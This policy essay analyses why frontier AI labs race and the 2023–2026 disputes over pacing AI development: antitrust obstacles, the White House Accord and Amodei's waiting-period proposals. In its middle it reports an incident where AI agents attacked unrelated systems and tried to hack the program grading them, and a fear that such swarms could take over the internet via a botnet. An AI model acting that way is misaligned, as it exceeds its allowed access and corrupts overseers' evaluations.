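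The argument about China is also useful to companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI's claim that strict rules on using copyrighted material would hurt the United States in the race. OpenAI may believe this, but it would have a reason to say so even if it didn't.

### Free models and the price of being ahead

A market explanation seems to fit China's economy poorly. The state directs much of the country's investment, and leading Chinese labs release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. These downloads don't produce the profit in Marx's circuit, which comes from selling something for more than it cost.

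Giving a model away can still be good business. Alibaba rents out computing power, so it gains when more people run AI. A lab with few chips can reach foreign users without paying to serve them, and customers who wouldn't send their data to a company in China may be willing to run its model on their own computers. Chinese labs also compete hard with one another for users and staff. DeepSeek fits this account less well, because it grew out of Liang's hedge fund, which could pay for research without outside investors. Belief may better explain why it gives its models away.

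Free models put commercial pressure on companies that charge for theirs, whatever the motive for releasing them. Suppose a paid model does work worth $100 a month to a customer, while a free model does work worth $80 and costs $5 to run. The free model leaves the customer $75 better off, so the paid model's owner can charge at most $25 to match it. If the free model improves until its work is worth $95, that maximum falls to $10. The owner can restore its price only by improving its own model.

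Businesses have noticed that they have cheaper options. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that some open-source models were "as good without the price tag" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). An American lab that wants to charge high prices therefore has to stay ahead of its rivals. This market explanation holds even if some rivals are following a government plan or have no interest in profit, as long as the labs that need revenue have to respond to them.

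### How much each explanation accounts for

Belief, and fear that someone worse would win, best explain why the race started when it did. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the company had plenty of money and computers. Yet it didn't release a chatbot to the public until 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT threatened its search business. The profit motive existed all along, but it took a group of believers to start the race. With different founders, it might have begun some years later.

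Since then, commercial competition has explained most of the AI race's scale. Belief alone couldn't have funded nearly $900 billion of commitments by one company, because most of the investors and suppliers behind them want a return. Competition also explains why a charity, a public benefit corporation and a division of Google, despite their very different structures, have all ended up training the largest models they can afford.

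State rivalry explains the chip controls and some of the arguments companies make against regulation. So far it explains less of the labs' speed, which customers and investors mostly fund. That could change if governments start to believe that one country can win the race.

The fear that a worse rival will win is the hardest motive to measure, because it leads people to do what ambitious people would do anyway. The feared rival was Google for OpenAI's founders and is now often China. Because the fear has persisted as the rival changed, it looks partly like a justification, though a sincere person could have had good reasons for it each time.

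If only one lab had more cautious leaders, its customers and staff would probably move to its rivals and the overall pace would hardly change, though it might change a great deal if all the labs had such leaders. Anthropic's founders can outvote their outside shareholders, and they chose to sign most of the contracts that now oblige them to grow. Competition puts a lab that slows down alone at a disadvantage, but the labs can still ask their governments to slow all of them at once.

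## Governments and laboratories dispute the speed of AI, 2023–2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on technologies that could wipe out humanity, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause, the first large attempt to slow every lab at once. The institute wanted governments to impose the pause if the labs didn't agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company that July.

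Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that the letter failed because no lab could be confident that the others would stop too, which is also the problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers couldn't have used the time well. He argues that the models of the day could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

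A way for labs to check on one another might have saved the 2023 pause if Felstead is right, but if Amodei is right, the pause would have achieved little even if every lab had joined. A ban on training may also disrupt a lab's work less than it seems to. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so the company could have kept to much of a six-month pause without changing its plans.

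### Speed becomes federal policy

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The Plan listed more than 90 policies, such as approving data centres faster, removing rules that held AI back and considering a state's AI laws when awarding some federal money. It also called for research into how models work and how to control them, so it was not purely accelerationist.

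David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, helped to write the Plan. He argues that the United States must beat China and that regulation hurts start-ups, whereas effective accelerationists argue from physics. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they protect it instead.

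The administration's allies also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block state AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. After another attempt stalled in December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress was still debating the issue in November 2026.

AI investors meanwhile built a lobby. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Meta set up super PACs of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

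Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 elections and take control in January, as Parekh notes. The result is weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties and voters had many other concerns. The new members' votes on state AI laws will be better evidence. So far the lobby hasn't won the federal override it wanted. Its existence also counts against the idea that nobody can slow the race, since investors would have little reason to spend $100 million opposing laws that couldn't affect it.

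### Why the labs changed their position

By the summer of 2026, people inside the labs were asking for limits. According to Felstead, METR, which tests AI models, had found that the length of the software tasks models could complete alone was doubling about every four months. In an essay on AI systems that design their own successors, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

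On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Employees risk much less by signing a letter than by threatening to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to bring Altman back.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. One of his two reasons for slowing down was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

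His other reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

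The incident alone is a weak reason to slow down, because a lab could fix a leaky test environment without delaying its next model. It is a stronger reason if Amodei is right about the speed of progress, because labs would then have only months to find such faults before they became much more dangerous.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab lets outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
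2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He hoped to gain a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

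Murphy (2026) reported the first responses in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported the Anthropic CEO's call. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period.

They hadn't agreed on what a slower pace would involve. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht describes pacing as setting the speed of development according to how well institutions are coping. He complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice, which makes pacing easy to support and hard to carry out. A lab could sincerely favour pacing in September and still reject every specific limit proposed later.

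### Why rivals can't simply agree

An agreement among the labs to slow down could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, whatever the reasons for them. These include agreements to limit output, and Felstead thinks a court might see a joint pause in developing AI models as one.

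Safety may not be an adequate defence even if a court weighs the benefits. A society of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic about AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't party to any sale. But testing this in court would take years, which a lab's lawyers have to consider.

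The law penalises the features that would make a pause work. To trust one another, the labs need a clear promise, a way to check it and a penalty for breaking it. In court, these would be evidence of an illegal agreement. Felstead's comparison of several designs, with the last column added here, shows the trade-off:

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Why a lab might trust its rivals to stop |
|---|---|---|
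| Each lab decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Public pressure only |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Uncertain, because one lab's failed test can still hold back another's product | The auditor checks them all |
| The labs sign a formal agreement | High | They have made binding promises to one another |
| A law requires the pause | Little | The government enforces it |

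On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that their case consists almost entirely of public statements. Two days after Amodei wrote that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from competition law, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief said that its work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun several weeks earlier.

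The consumers want treble damages, meaning three times the harm they can prove. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to if a court treats the alleged agreement as a limit on output. They do have to prove the agreement existed. Public support for the same idea from several executives may not be enough proof, especially as nobody had specified how much slower they would go.

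The labs asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration described the request as an attempt to keep new competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's critics in the antimonopoly movement were just as suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Labs can instead ask an agency to review a plan in advance, but Just Security notes that this often takes months. If METR's trend continues, the length of tasks that models can complete would quadruple during an eight-month review.

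It is reasonable to be suspicious of an antitrust exemption, because a cartel would also want permission to hold back new products. But an agreement among American labs alone could lower their prices, because free Chinese models would catch up with the American ones. To profit from a cartel, the labs would also need limits on free models, or they would have to save more on research than they lost in sales. They might manage the latter because they spend so much on research.

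Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that makes labs stop when their models cross specified thresholds. A company that obeys such a law isn't conspiring with anyone. The law would also solve the problem that defeated the 2023 letter, because labs wouldn't have to rely on one another's promises.

### The White House prefers self-policing

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his new official name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories as Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

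The Accord calls for four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

These are useful checks, but they don't limit how fast a lab can improve its models. A company could pass all four while training a much stronger model every month. The Accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". On the same day, OpenAI announced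 a range of more independent AI products.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. This seems inconsistent with Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture, since companies have more influence over standards they write themselves than over laws they lobby on.

### Two weeks, six weeks and two days

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, setting out five principles: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Under his proposal, the government could block a release, or training inside a lab, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He still thinks stopping development altogether is neither possible nor desirable.

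The most novel part is the speed limit, which would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable model before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment work, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

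The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays, all of them very uncertain:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, required from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
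| 14 days' wait at Anthropic, kept up as AI research speeds up | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The last figure is so small because research continues while the training run is delayed. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But he is talking about Anthropic's position in the race, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous AI will arrive. A lab that delays may lose the race without changing that date.

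The postponement wasn't mainly meant to delay capabilities. If the six weeks stop someone from stealing the model, they may do far more good than the estimate suggests. If a one-year delay must lower the risk of extinction by 0.74 percentage points to break even, a delay of two or three days needs to lower it by only about 0.005 points.

A waiting period postpones progress by less than its own length because the lab keeps working with its old model. If a new model lets a lab do research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did, the lab spends a 14-day wait on work that would have taken 9.3 days with the new model, so it loses 4.7 days. If the new model made research five times as fast, the lab would lose about 11 days. A waiting period therefore slows a lab most when AI is speeding up research most, which is when Amodei thinks a limit is needed. Unlike the delay from postponing a single training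 run, this loss recurs with each new model.

Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, along with caps on the computing power that labs use for AI research. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, resuming slowly if China refused. The two governments have at least begun to talk. Amodei's essay mentions a new hotline for reporting AI incidents.

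Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading after the November announcement. Investors may have thought that the delay was trivial, that it would prevent an expensive accident, or that new laws would hurt rivals more than Anthropic. The rise suggests that a lab can announce a short delay without a shareholder revolt.

### Why the labs say they want to slow down

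Amodei's own explanation is a "race to the top," in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and "market-like forces" lead its rivals to copy it. His main example is recruitment, where he uses competition for staff to counteract the race to the bottom. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

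The mechanism is believable for practices that recruits can see and rivals can adopt without losing much ground, such as inviting evaluators in. Waiting 60 days to use its best model sets a lab back further, and a rival may prefer to attract recruits with higher pay instead. Amodei also admits that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thus encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards its safety standards, which he considers far too low.

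The media scholar Dave Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't think the industry can restrain itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and wasn't worried enough to postpone the sale. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they hinder the company. Its decision in February to drop its promise to pause fits this prediction.

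Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks accept supervisors because governments make them. Without that requirement, Karpf thinks the evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. They would sit beside Anthropic's employees and do similar work for perhaps a fifth of the pay, so many would eventually want a job at Anthropic and have a reason not to embarrass it.

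Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already called on governments to require other labs to accept evaluators, and in November he proposed making testing compulsory and letting the government block models. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic can end its own measures at any time.

Semafor's technology editor offers a more commercial explanation in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026), suggesting that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. If so, a slowdown would let labs spend less on training and earn more from their existing models. This could be true even if the executives are also frightened. The explanation fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to keep raising money, better than Google, which can pay for much of its research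 from advertising.

Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture after Amodei's November proposals. Rules can protect large companies. Audits costing $50 million a year would take less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million. A law that applied only to the largest developers would not impose this cost on start-ups.

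Some details of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as regulatory capture. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and he says obeying a federal law shouldn't protect a company from negligence lawsuits. A company trying to write its own rules would probably want a single weak federal law and protection from lawsuits. The labs' request for a broad antitrust exemption fits Sacks's charge better.

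Even an accelerationist might want to slow AI development down, because an accident could delay it for longer. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), the writer Venkatesh Rao sums up the idea with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which adapts a military saying that people who hurry make mistakes and finish later. Nuclear power is a good example, because the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island helped to create the caution that Andreessen complains about. If AI developers could avoid a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would lead to a ten-year ban by waiting a year, they would lose as much time as they saved on average. If the chance were any higher, waiting would be faster on average.

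### Events that would separate the explanations

These explanations overlap, since an executive can be frightened, short of money and pleased to burden a rival at the same time, but they lead to different expectations about what the labs will do.

| Explanation | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the top | Rivals copy Anthropic's waiting period without a law | A year passes and none of them does |
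| The industry can't restrain itself | Labs weaken their promises when keeping them costs customers | A lab keeps a costly promise while a rival overtakes it |
| Business models | Labs cut spending on training, and lose interest in pacing when money is easy to raise | Labs use the time and computing power they save for safety research |
| Regulatory capture | Labs support rules that burden newcomers and free models | Labs campaign for a law that restricts only the largest developers |
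| Pacing as a faster route | Labs support limits that prevent a backlash, and want them lifted once the danger of one has passed | Labs want to keep the limits even when nobody is threatening stricter ones |

An early test could come if a rival releases a much better model before Anthropic starts its delayed training run in January. Amodei has said the company will wait longer if it needs to. If Anthropic finished its security work late but still started the run in January, Karpf's view would look stronger. If it waited and lost customers, that would be good evidence that it was sincere, but not that other labs would do the same.

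A bill in the new Congress would test more of the explanations at once if it required a 90-day wait at the few largest labs, exempted small developers, kept the right to sue and left states free to go further. The labs could no longer say that competition law prevented them from slowing down together. Sacks's theory implies that they would try to extend the burden to smaller companies or remove the parts that hurt only them. Karpf would expect them to praise the bill and ask for exceptions. If Amodei's account is right, at least Anthropic would lobby for the bill as written, and one or two rivals might join it.

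Trump, who has promised not to "stifle" AI, could veto the bill. The labs' lobbying would still be informative, because they would have to say which limits they accept and how many days they are willing to wait.
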